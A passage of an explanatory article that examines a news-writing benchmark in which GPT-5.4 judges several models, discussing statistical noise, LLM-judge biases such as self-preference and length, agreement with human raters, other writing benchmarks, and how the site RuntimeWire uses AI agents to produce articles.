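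If the standard deviation is assumed to be 0.1 for every pair, GLM-5.3-Flash's lead of 0.067 over Claude Opus 5 (Fast) has a p-value of about 0.04. That would be significant in a single test planned in advance, but it isn't once the threshold is adjusted for comparisons with five rivals. The lead over Gemini 3.7 Flash isn't significant at the adjusted threshold either. Only DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 is clearly worse, so GLM-5.3-Flash could plausibly rank anywhere from first to fifth.

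On the same assumptions, DeepSeek's deficit looks larger than chance would produce. Its model finished 0.150 behind Gemini, which is 3.5 standard errors if each model's standard error is 0.03. But missing a single reference-answer task lowers a model's score by 0.083, more than the gap between first and fifth place, and DeepSeek's total of 8.6 could include up to two such misses.

If DeepSeek missed neither of the two questions with reference answers, it received only 66 marks out of 100 on the judged tasks, a deficit far too large to be chance. If it missed one, it received 76, which is still clearly behind GLM-5.3-Flash, with a p-value of about 0.01 at best. If it missed both, it received 86, slightly more than Opus 5 or Gemini received if they got both right. Its differences from GLM-5.3-Flash would then have a standard deviation of at least 0.36, and the p-value would be just over 0.05.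 DeepSeek's last place is therefore probably real, but without the task scores we cannot rule out that two questions caused most of the deficit.

### Evaluations that report their own noise

The team behind Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites, published *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) in the same month as Editorial Craft. It tested twelve models as coding agents, giving each model three attempts at each of 21 tasks. Kryukov and Petrov advise readers to treat the results as "21 observations with ±5 points of noise, not 63 independent trials", because repeated attempts at one task provide little information about performance on other tasks. Claude Opus 5 completed 58 of the 63 runs, and Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 completed 57 each, so the gap at the top is well within the stated noise.

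Even ±5 points may be too narrow. If a model's three attempts at a task always ended the same way, a 92 percent score on 21 tasks would have a standard error of about 6 points and a 95 percent interval of about ±12 points.

*TraceDance* (2026), a collection of 107 small benchmarks of agent behaviour, gives an interval for each model's rank. Its developers drew 5,000 random samples of 107 benchmarks from the collection, allowing repeats within a sample, and ranked the models on each one. Claude Opus 4.8 came first in 99.9 percent of the samples. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was third in the published table, with a 95 percent interval of second to fifth. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports how many models are statistically indistinguishable from the leader.

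Even tests with hundreds of prompts often cannot separate neighbouring models. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on ten models' answers to three well-known benchmarks. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked the same leading models every time. Yet four to six of the nine neighbouring pairs in its rankings were too close to separate, mainly because the benchmarks had too few prompts. The smallest had 80 two-part prompts.

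Ayyagari recommends running the judge at least five times and publishing a list of neighbouring models in the ranking that the test cannot tell apart. RuntimeWire could afford this, since it estimates that one full run of the four models with listed costs comes to about 42 cents in total, excluding the judge. Repeated runs would show how much the answers and marks vary, but would still cover only twelve tasks. To confirm a lead as small as 0.025, RuntimeWire would probably have to write many more tasks.

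## Can GPT-5.4 be trusted to grade news writing?

GPT-5.4 can probably tell a good news story from a poor one, but there is little reason to think its marks can rank five similar models correctly. Repeated marking would average out random variation but not bias, because a judge that favours one style will favour it on every reading. In tests of similar judges, such biases have been larger than GLM-5.3-Flash's lead.

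### How a judge marks an answer

The tester's software sends the judge a prompt containing the task, one model's answer, the rubric and an instruction to give a mark. The judge produces the mark as it produces any other text, by predicting what comes next, so an 8 means that "8" was a likely continuation of the prompt. The judge doesn't do a separate calculation, such as counting errors, unless instructed to.

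A lot therefore depends on the rubric. RuntimeWire mentions a fixed rubric on its leaderboard page but does not print it there. Without it, readers cannot tell whether GPT-5.4 marked accuracy, structure and style separately, or how heavily it penalized factual errors.

The method became popular through a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. In it, GPT-4's preferences matched people's more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people matched each other. Zheng and colleagues also described several biases, including position bias, in which a judge comparing two answers is swayed by which one comes first. Testers can counter it by running each comparison twice with the order swapped, as Pombal, Rei and Martins did in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Editorial Craft avoids the problem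 because GPT-5.4 marked one answer at a time.

### A preference for familiar text

Models used as judges tend to favour their own answers, a bias called self-preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured it with 620 questions from practising US doctors. Eight models answered every question, then each ranked all eight answers, which were unnamed and in random order. A model's own answer may really be the best, so the researchers compared the rank it gave that answer with the average rank from the other seven judges. All eight judges placed their own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. The bias was largest in OpenAI's two models, GPT-5.6 Sol (2.94 places) and GPT-5.6 Terra (2.22), which are newer relatives of GPT-5.4.

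Hiding the names did not reduce the bias. When Ansari and colleagues repeated 200 of the questions with every answer labelled, the bias fell by only 0.09 places. Most of the bias seems to come from phrasing, formatting and choice of detail, which remain when the names are removed. It therefore matters little whether GPT-5.4 could see which model had written each story.

No OpenAI model took part in Editorial Craft, so GPT-5.4 never graded its own work, and direct self-preference cannot explain the ranking. But a judge can also score some competitors' models more generously than others. Pombal and colleagues measured this on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with yes-or-no criteria for a good reply. They compared each judge's scores with the majority vote of five models from different families, then subtracted the judge's general strictness or generosity. The table shows how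 GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, scored six of the twelve models tested by this measure.

| Model that wrote the replies | GPT-5's lean, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +4.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | +2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | +2.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B (Alibaba) | +1.1 |
| GPT-oss-120B (OpenAI) | −1.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | −2.6 |

GPT-5's treatment of Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3 27B differed by about 5 points, although OpenAI made neither. GLM-5.3-Flash beat Step-3.7-flash by 3 marks out of 100 on the judged tasks. GPT-5.4 may well be less biased than GPT-5, and the five voting models have biases too, so the figures can't be applied directly to this benchmark. But they do show that an outside judge's bias can be large enough to change the order of the models near the top.

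Researchers disagree about what causes self-preference. One possible cause is familiarity. Ansari and colleagues cite work by Wataoka and colleagues in which judges rated text they found predictable more highly than people did. But Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was less strongly linked to predictability than to length and to a judge's ability to identify its own writing. They also cite an experiment by Li and colleagues in which judges favoured models trained on the judges' output. If any of the six entrants had trained on text from OpenAI's models, GPT-5.4 might have given it a higher score for that reason, and the published scores would not reveal this.

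Some apparent self-preference may be uncertainty about which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adjusts for this by using other models of matching ability as a baseline. The adjustment removed almost 99 percent of the measured self-preference on a set of maths problems, but seven of the 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) found that judges with different trained characters gave the same stories different marks, but favoured stories from their own model family only slightly.

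RuntimeWire changed its judge in October 2026, but a newer judge isn't necessarily a fairer one. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

A small public leaderboard shows how hard it is to tell from raw marks whether a judge favours its own answers. For *The Ed-o-meter*, Yau (2026) ran 17 models on 28 everyday tasks and used Claude Fable 5 to mark the quality of the answers. In Yau's judge-bias matrix, Fable 5 gave itself 9.3 out of 10 and the models it judged independently 8.6 to 8.7. The gap may reflect bias or better answers from Fable 5, whose own average covers only 11 of the 28 tasks. Fable 5 also gave Kimi K3 a higher mark than itself, 9.5.

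### Length and high marks

Longer answers tend to get higher marks. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, answers twice as long scored 0.59 points higher on a 0-to-5 scale (about 1.2 marks out of 10), after adjustment for the question, the judge and the model that wrote the answer. GLM-5.3-Flash's lead over Step-3.7-flash averages 0.3 marks per judged task, about a quarter of that difference. If length raised GPT-5.4's marks for news writing as much, answers 19 percent longer could account for GLM-5.3-Flash's whole lead (2^0.25 ≈ 1.19).

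Longer answers in the medical study probably deserved some of their extra marks, since completeness was one of the five criteria and a longer answer can cover more. But judges also reward length that adds nothing. Ansari and colleagues describe an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long answers kept their high marks even when paired with unrelated questions. In a headline or a lede (the opening of a news story), extra words usually make the writing worse. Editorial Craft's requested lengths should limit the advantage of wordy models, if GPT-5.4 detected when an answer ran over.

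Marks also bunch near the top of the scale. If the top five models all got both reference-answer tasks right, their averages on the judged tasks ran from 8.4 to 9.3 out of 10. If GPT-5.4 gave only whole marks, GLM-5.3-Flash's 93 marks over ten tasks include at least three 10s. A 10 leaves no room to reward a better answer, so it is hard to separate good writing from excellent writing with this test.

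One likely reason for the bunching is that rubrics describe what a decent answer contains, and any capable model supplies most of it. The judges in the medical study ranked Claude Opus 5 first 69.3 percent of the time and the small model Qwen 3.8 27B first only 0.3 percent of the time. Their marks were much closer, with Qwen's answers receiving about 66 percent of the available marks and Opus 5's receiving 92 percent.

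Language models can be generous markers compared with people. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports this of university essays. General generosity doesn't affect the order in Editorial Craft, because the same judge marked all six models, but it does make 0.942 a poor guide to quality in absolute terms. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work by the standard it expects of its employees, and its figures are much lower. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models in October, both newer than any entrant in Editorial Craft, met 65 percent of the criteria for human employees. Epoch counts that as a failure, since every piece of work would have needed revision or rejection. None of the six models in a later round met the standard either, according to Hong (2026),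 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

### Errors that a judge misses or forgives

A polished story with an invented quotation is worse than a clumsy but accurate one, but a judge influenced by polish may score the polished story higher. GPT-5.4 can check a story against any notes in its prompt. Unless it can search the web, it has to rely on its training for other facts, and its training data is often older than the facts in a news story.

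Judges make mistakes even when checking requires no outside knowledge. Pombal and colleagues tested twelve judges on IFEval, a benchmark whose instructions a program can verify, such as a ban on commas. The judges' verdicts were correct between 81 and 91 percent of the time. GPT-5 was among the best and got about one verdict in eleven wrong. Precise criteria didn't prevent self-preference either. On programming problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own faulty code as faulty code from unrelated models.

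An LLM judge may also notice a serious fault and deduct too little for it. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai bar exam essay that left out the decisive section of the law. One examiner gave it 1 mark because of the omission, while two others gave it 7 and 8. Claude Opus 4.6 pointed out the omission but still gave 5.5, the same mark as GPT-5.4 Pro, and a Gemini model gave 6. This is only one essay, and the examiners themselves disagreed about it. But an editor who rejects a story for naming the wrong suspect is marking like the strict examiner, and a judge that gives middling marks would treat that story as a fair attempt.

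### How often judges agree with people

The closest evidence to Editorial Craft comes from *Benchmarking Agentic Newswriting via Journalistic Workflows* (2025), in which two OpenAI models wrote their own versions of 100 news articles by people. Human readers and language-model judges then chose between pairs of articles. When GPT-4 gave a single overall verdict, it agreed with the readers in 53 percent of 283 comparisons. Random guessing would average 50 percent, with a standard error of about 3 points, so chance could explain this result.

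Agreement rose to 72 percent when GPT-4 judged six qualities separately, among them factual consistency, readability and journalistic style. The same change raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement from 59 to 69 percent. How well a model judges can depend heavily on how the tester words and divides the rubric, so it matters that the text of RuntimeWire's rubric is missing.

GPT-4 is much older than GPT-5.4, and newer judges probably do better. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on ten pairs of AI-written research reports, with five experts comparing each pair. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58 percent of the time. Because the test used so few reports, the 95 percent interval for GPT-5.5's agreement runs from 54 to 80 percent. It may therefore have agreed with the experts no more often than they agreed with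 each other, though that would still be a respectable result.

The figure is similar for fiction. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) built LitBench, whose test set has 2,480 pairs of stories from Reddit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best ready-made judge they tried, agreed with human preferences 73 percent of the time. Those preferences came from an online forum, and professional editors might have chosen differently.

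Professionals' opinions are rarer in this research, and they show that agreement depends on the quality in question:

- **News selection.** In *Public Service Algorithm* (2025), language models rated news articles by editorial values. The best models' top five overlapped 75 percent with the human panel's. Models and people agreed more on depth of analysis than on whether an article was forward-looking, a quality on which the people often disagreed too.
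- **Summaries.** *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares two judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, with experts and crowd workers. The judges were much closer to the experts than the crowd was on coherence, consistency and relevance. On fluency, both judges agreed with the experts less than chance would predict.
- **Patents.** *Vibe Patenting* (2026) compares a judge's marks with a patent attorney's. The overall correlation was 0.717, where 1 would be a perfect match in ordering and spacing. For the strength of the patent's claims it was only 0.103.

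The fluency result raises doubts about Editorial Craft because editors spend much of their time improving the flow of sentences. However, that result comes from smaller judges than GPT-5.4, and from summaries rather than whole stories. In the patent result, despite an overall correlation of 0.717, raising the judge's score did not necessarily improve the work in the attorney's eyes. Similarly, an editor might not prefer a story that GPT-5.4 scores three marks higher.

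### The case for using one

Cost is the main argument for using a language model as a judge. Ansari and colleagues collected 13,760 judgments from their eight models, most of them covering eight answers or conversations at a time, but their doctors had not finished reviewing the same material when the paper was published. A model also applies the same rubric to every answer without getting tired. Human marking is an imperfect standard for comparison, as the bar examiners' marks of 1, 7 and 8 show.

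Judges are also fairly dependable when the difference in quality is large. For 100 of the medical questions, Ansari and colleagues removed the rubric and asked the judges to rank the answers by overall quality alone. The judges kept the same preference in 91.5 percent of pairs, but they reproduced the exact order of all eight answers only 16.1 percent of the time, because answers of similar quality swapped places. If GPT-5.4 behaves similarly, and if the low total for DeepSeek's model came from the judged tasks, GPT-5.4's marks are decent evidence that this model wrote worse news copy than the others. Similar behavior would also make the marks poor evidence that GLM-5.3-Flash wrote better copy than Step-3.7-flash or Qwen3.8 Flash.

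### A better way to mark the same tasks

RuntimeWire could have used a program to count words without error, leaving GPT-5.4 to mark the writing. But checks that depend on meaning need to be written carefully. One of Yau's checks failed three vegetarian recipes for mentioning forbidden ingredients, in phrases such as "uses no fish sauce".

Several judges are better than one for grading the writing itself. When Pombal and colleagues replaced single judges with a majority vote of five models from different families, accuracy stayed the same or improved and self-preference fell, though it didn't disappear. The strength of the judges contributed more to the improvement than their variety. The older version of a fiction benchmark described in Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* used seven judges and a rubric of 16 questions. If RuntimeWire used a panel that included Claude or Gemini, self-preference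 would return because both had models in the test, but the software could ignore each judge's marks for models from its own maker.

The same fiction benchmark has since replaced marks out of 10 with direct comparisons between stories. That could help with the bunching of scores at the top of Editorial Craft, because a judge that gives two ledes a 9 may still be able to choose between them. Six models make 15 pairs, so comparing them on ten tasks in both orders would take 300 verdicts per judge. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference is worse in direct comparisons than in single marking, which is another reason not to let judges grade models from their own makers.

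RuntimeWire could also publish the rubric and have working editors mark the same answers without seeing the models' names. Comparing their marks with the judge's would show which criteria GPT-5.4 grades reliably. It may, for example, be able to judge structure but not style. Six models' answers to ten judged tasks, at roughly 340 words each, come to about 20,000 words, which an editor could read and mark in a day or two. With enough editing data, RuntimeWire could train a specialised grader on the changes that editors make, an approach related to the edit-based rewards in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025).

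## Do other tests of writing agree?

Other tests only partly support the Editorial Craft result. GLM-5.3-Flash is level with the leaders on one benchmark of analytical writing, but it answered in only about half of its attempts. It is not in the top 15 of a large creative-writing ranking based on readers' votes. RuntimeWire ran a bigger comparison of its own in October and did not include the model.

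### RuntimeWire's October comparison

On 4 October 2026 RuntimeWire published results for nine models on 200 tasks that it had sampled from three existing benchmarks. Fifty tasks came from NEWSAGENT, which tests news reporting, 100 from the software company Vectara's test of whether summaries stick to their source, and 50 from a short-story benchmark by the developer Lech Mazur. Each benchmark counted for a third of an overall score out of 100.

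OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol Pro led with 97.6. GLM 5.3 Prime, a different model from GLM-5.3-Flash, scored 81.4. Step 3.7 Flash came last with 61.2, although it had ranked second of six in August. On story writing alone, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1.00, GLM 5.3 Prime 0.97 and Step 3.7 Flash 0.49.

Because GLM-5.3-Flash wasn't entered, its first place remains untested by the site that awarded it. Step's fall might seem to show that the August ranking was unreliable, but the tasks, the rivals and the judge had all changed. Most of Step's deficit also seems to come from fiction, which Editorial Craft did not include. If the overall score is a plain average of the three suites, story writing cost Step this much against GLM 5.3 Prime:

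(0.97 − 0.49) ÷ 3 = 0.16, or 16 points out of 100

News and summarisation together account for only about 4 of the 20.2 points between the two models. On those two suites, Step averaged roughly 0.67 and GLM 5.3 Prime 0.74. Step could be decent at writing news but poor at writing novels, in which case the two RuntimeWire tests don't conflict much.

By the same arithmetic, GPT-6.1 Sol Pro won on news and summarisation. Even with a perfect story score, it must have averaged at least 0.96 on those tasks, well above 0.74, to reach 97.6 overall. However, the judge this time was GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, another OpenAI model, which brought a risk of self-preference that the August test had avoided.

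RuntimeWire also noted that grading was incomplete for all nine models, so the whole ranking is provisional. If it left out the missing marks, each average rests on fewer tasks than advertised. If it counted them as zero, they lowered scores for reasons unrelated to writing. For example, a model averaging 0.90 on 40 graded stories would drop to 0.72 if ten ungraded stories counted as zero. Missing marks could explain part of Step's 0.49, though a very large number would have to be missing to explain all of it.

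### What the three suites test

*Benchmarking Agentic Newswriting via Journalistic Workflows* describes NEWSAGENT, a test that treats reporting as a series of steps. It uses 6,237 articles that the BBC and the Associated Press published in June and early July 2025, each split into historical background and firsthand material, such as quotations and descriptions of the event. The model receives the headline, the date and the firsthand material, and has to find the background itself. It can search a database that hides anything published after the story's date, add what it finds to a draft, or remove items from the draft. After at most 20 of these actions, a final step turns the collected items into a readable article.

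In the original NEWSAGENT experiments, on models from 2024 and 2025, the models chose different background material from the journalists. In the simpler of two set-ups, GPT-4o's searches found on average 29 percent of the background items in the published article, and about a third of the items it retrieved were in that article. The judge, GPT-4, did not mark the models down for this. The journalists' own articles did not have the highest win rates, and the open-weight model Qwen3-32B did well partly by adding more history.

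In its version of a BBC story about the footballer Kirsty Maclean joining Liverpool, for example, Qwen added that the move "signals the club's commitment to strengthening its squad". Most editors would cut that line because it adds nothing to the news of the transfer. Across the experiments, articles with this kind of extra context tended to get higher marks for importance and journalistic style, while the human articles were shorter and scored comparably on factual consistency and objectivity.

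None of the models used the remove action in NEWSAGENT. They only searched for material and inserted it before stopping. Cutting is a large part of an editor's job, so NEWSAGENT tests assembling a story better than it tests editing one. It has no close equivalent to Editorial Craft's editing tasks.

NEWSAGENT used only models released before June 2025, so that none could have memorised the articles. The models in RuntimeWire's October comparison are much newer and may have been trained on the published stories. RuntimeWire also hasn't explained how it scored its 50 tasks. NEWSAGENT normally compares two articles and picks the better one, and those results can be turned into a score from 0 to 1 in several ways.

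The summarisation suite tests something narrower, which is how often a model hallucinates by making claims that the source document contradicts or doesn't support. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* explains that Vectara has tracked models' hallucination rates since 2023. A specialised model called HHEM detects hallucinations automatically. Because such detectors miss some hallucinations, Vectara later built FaithJudge, which gives a language model human-labelled examples before it checks a new text. Vectara has since launched a larger and harder set of documents, designed to challenge GPT-5-generation models.

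This is probably the most useful of the three suites for a newsroom, because an invented detail in a summary of a court ruling can do real damage. But a summary can be faithful to its source and still be badly written or wrong. One that copies three dull sentences from the source contains no hallucinations, and one that repeats an error in the source also passes.

In Mazur's benchmark, every model writes short stories from the same briefs, each with ten required elements, including a character, an object, a setting, a motivation and a tone. Meeting so many constraints at once is somewhat like writing to a strict news format, but a reporter can't invent details to fit the brief as a fiction writer can. Since this suite makes up a third of RuntimeWire's overall score and accounts for most of the gap between Step and GLM 5.3 Prime, the October total measures general writing ability more than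 news writing.

### Fronset's test of analytical writing

The best support for the August result comes from Fronset, a company that measures models on many kinds of business task and sells a service that sends each task to a cheap model judged good enough for it. It therefore has a commercial interest in finding cheap models that do well. Fronset's *GLM-5.3 Flash Ties Grok 4.7 for a Third of the Price* reports results, from data dated 31 October 2026, for analytical writing that has to keep its references to sources intact:

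| Model | Score out of 10 | Price per run |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 9.37 ± 0.23 | $0.12 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.24 ± 0.20 | $0.04 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.08 ± 0.13 | $0.18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8.66 ± 0.37 | $0.23 |

Fronset's scoring resembles Editorial Craft's in that one judge marks each answer from 0 to 10 against a rubric, but Fronset's rubric is public and its scores come with 95 percent confidence intervals (*Scores You Can — and Cannot — Trust Yet*, 2026). The company ranks a model on a task only if the interval is no wider than ±0.2, which ruled out 74 percent of the 11,284 combinations of model and task. GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi K3 meet the standard here, while Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 narrowly or clearly miss it.

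Fronset calls the top three models tied because their intervals overlap. A more exact check combines the two margins. For Grok 4.7 and GLM-5.3-Flash, treating the errors as independent, the margin on the difference is:

√(0.23² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.30

Grok's lead of 0.13 is well within the margin, so the two are level on this evidence. GLM-5.3-Flash leads Opus 5.5 by 0.58, which is more than the margin of 0.42 for that pair. GLM-5.3-Flash also finished ahead of an older Opus, Claude Opus 5 (Fast), on Editorial Craft, but that result has weaker statistical support.

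But these scores cover only the attempts that produced an answer, and GLM-5.3-Flash produced one in 52 percent of its attempts. Fronset's *Answer Coverage and Conditional Quality* (2026) explains that a declined or empty call receives no score, so it doesn't lower the average. Editorial Craft instead gives a failed task 0.

The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. Fronset's *High Quality Scores Often Come With Low Answer Rates* gives both figures for six models on the analytical writing task. Multiplying them shows what each model would average if every unanswered attempt counted as 0, as in Editorial Craft:

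| Model | Score when it answers | Answer rate | Average with failures as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Inkling | 8.42 | 90% | 7.6 |
| Xiaomi MiMo V2.6 Flash | 8.18 | 66% | 5.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.24 | 52% | 4.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.88 | 50% | 4.4 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 8.20 | 32% | 2.6 |
| Xiaomi MiMo V2.6 Pro | 8.52 | 30% | 2.6 |

GLM-5.3-Flash has the best score of the six models when it answers, but it comes third under Editorial Craft's rule, far behind a model that writes worse answers but usually returns one. The first column of figures shows how well a model writes, but the last column matters at least as much to someone running an automated newsroom, where a missing story is a problem.

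The two tests also have conflicting results on GLM-5.3-Flash's reliability. Its August score was too high for it to have failed any of the twelve tasks, but a model that answers 52 percent of the time would complete all twelve only about once in 2,600 tries. Either that rate didn't apply to RuntimeWire's test, or RuntimeWire repeated calls that failed.

GLM-5.3-Flash may fail to answer the analytical task more often because the task is long, which gives it more chances to hit a time or token limit before the answer appears. Each run costs $0.04, which is 200 times RuntimeWire's estimate for an editing task and enough to buy 80,000 output tokens at Z.ai's list price. The model does better on other work in the same benchmark. Fronset reports that it answers 70 percent of the time when writing short public replies and 89 percent when choosing authoritative sources. At 89 percent, it would answer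 twelve tasks in a row about one time in four.

If the failures are random, two attempts would produce an answer 77 percent of the time and four attempts 95 percent. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, each usable answer costs about $0.077 on average, less than one run of Grok 4.7. But a prompt that fails once may keep failing for the same reason. The comparison is also one-sided, as Fronset admits, because it includes no answer rates on this task for Grok 4.7 or Kimi K3.

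The model's standing also changes with the kind of writing. In Fronset's *The Best Summarizer Is Not the Best Synthesizer* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash scored 8.46 ± 0.18 on short structured summaries, clearly behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 8.97 ± 0.16. On analytical writing, GLM-5.3-Flash led Muse Spark by 9.22 to 7.98, even though the two tasks are similar and belong to the same benchmark, with the same scoring. First place on twelve short editing tasks is therefore weak evidence that the model would also come first on other kinds of writing, such as long features.

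### Readers' votes and fiction rankings

The tests so far rely on automated marking or on judges with a rubric. Arena (2026) uses votes instead. Visitors to the site type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and choose the one they prefer. The site turns the wins and losses into ratings. Its creative-writing ranking of 22 November 2026 covers 425 models and about 1.5 million votes. Claude Fable 5.2 led with a rating of 1,525.

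GLM-5.3-Flash is not among the top 15, and the 15th model has a rating of 1,482. *Chinese LLMs Advance on Arena AI Leaderboard*, a short item on a personal website, reports that GLM-5.3-Flash entered Arena's coding ranking in seventh place in late August, so it took part in the text tests. Its position and margin of error for creative writing are unclear.

Gemini 3.7 Flash, which finished fifth in Editorial Craft, was 13th here with 1,487, at a high reasoning setting. If GLM-5.3-Flash is in the ranking, voters therefore put these two models in the opposite order from GPT-5.4. The disagreement could be tiny, though. On the usual scale for such ratings, the chance that a model rated d points higher wins a vote is:

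P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A difference of 5 points, the smallest possible between these two, gives Gemini 50.7 percent of the votes, while a difference of 100 points would give it 64 percent. Even the top-ranked model, Claude Fable 5.2, would beat Gemini 3.7 Flash only about 55 percent of the time, so small differences in rank are weak evidence of a difference in quality.

Arena's votes and GPT-5.4's judgments seem to agree that DeepSeek's model is weaker than Gemini. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has an Arena rating of 1,408, which means Gemini 3.7 Flash would win about 61 percent of votes against it. DeepSeek's model also finished well behind Gemini in RuntimeWire's August test, although that test used the 0731 version and the one in Arena's ranking may be older.

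Votes avoid the biases of a language-model judge, but they are flawed evidence about news writing. People using the creative-writing category mostly ask for stories and poems, and they seldom have reason to check facts. Visitors who favor a florid opening are also applying almost the opposite of a news editor's standard.

Mazur's own leaderboard doesn't include GLM-5.3-Flash, because its current ranking dates from April 2026, four months before the model came out. Two earlier Z.ai models, GLM-5 and GLM-5.1, placed ninth and tenth of 23. Their ratings were effectively tied at 0.52 and 0.48, with 95 percent intervals of −0.07 to 1.10 and 0.27 to 0.75. GPT-5.4, which RuntimeWire later chose as its judge, led with 4.04. The ranking also leaves out failures, so Claude Opus 4.7 placed third based on the stories it completed, even though it refused 53 of 400 story prompts.

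GLM-5.3-Flash also appears to have no published score on EQ-Bench's creative-writing test, which uses 32 prompts, or on WritingBench, which covers a wider range of practical writing. Scores on both would have been useful for comparison, since neither test depends on RuntimeWire's tasks.

On 2 September, NC Bench (2026) had GLM-5.3-Flash write a horror scene at maximum reasoning effort and checked it automatically for bad writing habits. The model got full marks for avoiding clichés, adverbs in dialogue tags and stock character names, but only 63 percent for avoiding words that AI models overuse. The scene took seven and a half minutes and cost $0.0031, about fifteen times RuntimeWire's estimate for an editing task. The checks don't measure whether the scene is frightening, and one scene is too little to compare the model with others.

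## What does a high score say about work in a newsroom?

A high score on Editorial Craft is evidence that a model can turn the facts in a prompt into competent short copy. Every newsroom needs that skill, but many of the worst mistakes in journalism happen before the writing starts, when someone accepts a false fact or misses the real story. RuntimeWire is a useful case for comparing the test with the job, because its founder has described how its AI agents produce the news.

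### How RuntimeWire makes an article

Ryan Merket, an entrepreneur and investor in Austin, Texas, launched the site on 15 May 2026 to cover startups and AI. He argued that month in *How I Built RuntimeWire* (2026) that one person with the right automation could publish more than a newsroom but could not out-report one. He wrote that scoops that require phone calls to fifteen people would still need human reporters.

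The process starts with a program that checks every 30 seconds which of its sources are due for a visit. The sources include news feeds, web pages and accounts on the social networks X and Threads. When the program finds a post on X, it collects the author's whole thread, up to about 50 posts, because the first post rarely contains the full story. It saves each item in a database as a candidate, with a rough guess at its category.

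An agent that Merket calls the assignment editor then selects the stories. It looks at up to 25 candidates at a time, removes duplicates, scores the rest for news value and drops anything more than about 48 hours old. In May this agent ran on gpt-5-mini, a small and fast OpenAI model. Merket wrote that he had tuned the agent more than any other part of the system.

A reporter agent drafts the chosen stories and a copy-desk agent edits them. The software adds an image, tags and links to the companies and people involved, then publishes the article immediately or puts it in a queue. It also makes a narrated video, a podcast episode and an email recap.

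In *A replay of the "are bloggers journalists?" debate but with AI*, Ingram reports Merket's figures for RuntimeWire's first 11 weeks. The site published 1,627 articles, about 21 a day, which drew 205,000 page views, about 126 each. Some articles had almost no readers, while the most popular had tens of thousands. The published articles were 2.3 percent of 71,796 stories. Ingram describes all of these as written stories, but the larger number may count candidate stories instead, because Merket says selection comes before drafting.

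Merket told WIRED that the site costs about $100 a day to run, which works out at just under $5 per published article. That figure excludes his own labour. Salkever, a former technology editor at *BusinessWeek* who now works for a foundation that promotes AI agents, reports that Merket works 14 to 16 hours a day. Even at $20 an hour, a 15-hour day would add $300.

Merket is also more involved than the phrase "AI newsroom" suggests. About half the stories begin with something he notices, according to Salkever, and over a recent month he made the final decision to publish on roughly six in ten. The other four in ten went out without his sign-off. That doesn't fit well with the site's ethics page, which Gizmodo's *An AI-Powered News Site Scooped Human Journalists. Now What?* quotes as promising that the pipeline "starts and ends with people", or with Merket's email to Ingram, which described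 a human editor who makes the final call.

*AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes other such outlets in the United States, Canada, Croatia and Italy, with varying levels of human review. Ingram discusses The Dissent, a San Francisco news site that a portfolio analyst runs in his spare time for under $1,000 a month. Its agents have names and personalities, and the site promises to show who wrote and reviewed each story and what material went into it.

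### Where the benchmark fits

Editorial Craft's twelve tasks most resemble the work of the reporter and copy-desk agents. A model in the test receives a short prompt and returns a short text. It doesn't have to watch hundreds of sources or pick about 21 stories a day from more than 900 candidates, if that is what Merket's larger figure counts. Much of RuntimeWire's editorial judgment goes into that choice, and a model that writes excellent ledes could still choose dull or misleading stories.

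There is no public evidence that Editorial Craft decided which model writes RuntimeWire's articles. Merket's May post predates the test by three months, and the only model it is known to mention, gpt-5-mini, selects stories. GLM-5.3-Flash's first place doesn't show that RuntimeWire adopted it, though the site may well have used the results, since it would be natural to test models on work it needs done. Praise for articles published before the model's release can't count in the model's favour.

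The site can at least compare the benchmark's costs with its budget. Suppose each of 21 daily articles takes ten short calls to a model, each producing 450 tokens of text and 5,000 reasoning tokens. At Z.ai's list price, GLM-5.3-Flash would cost about 60 cents a day. Gemini 3.7 Flash would cost about $4.40 at Google's introductory rate, and Claude Opus 5 (Fast) about $60. Opus would take up much of a $100 budget, but switching from Gemini to GLM-5.3-Flash would save less than $4 a day. For a site of this size, a slightly more accurate model would easily be worth the extra cost.

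### The Black Hat story

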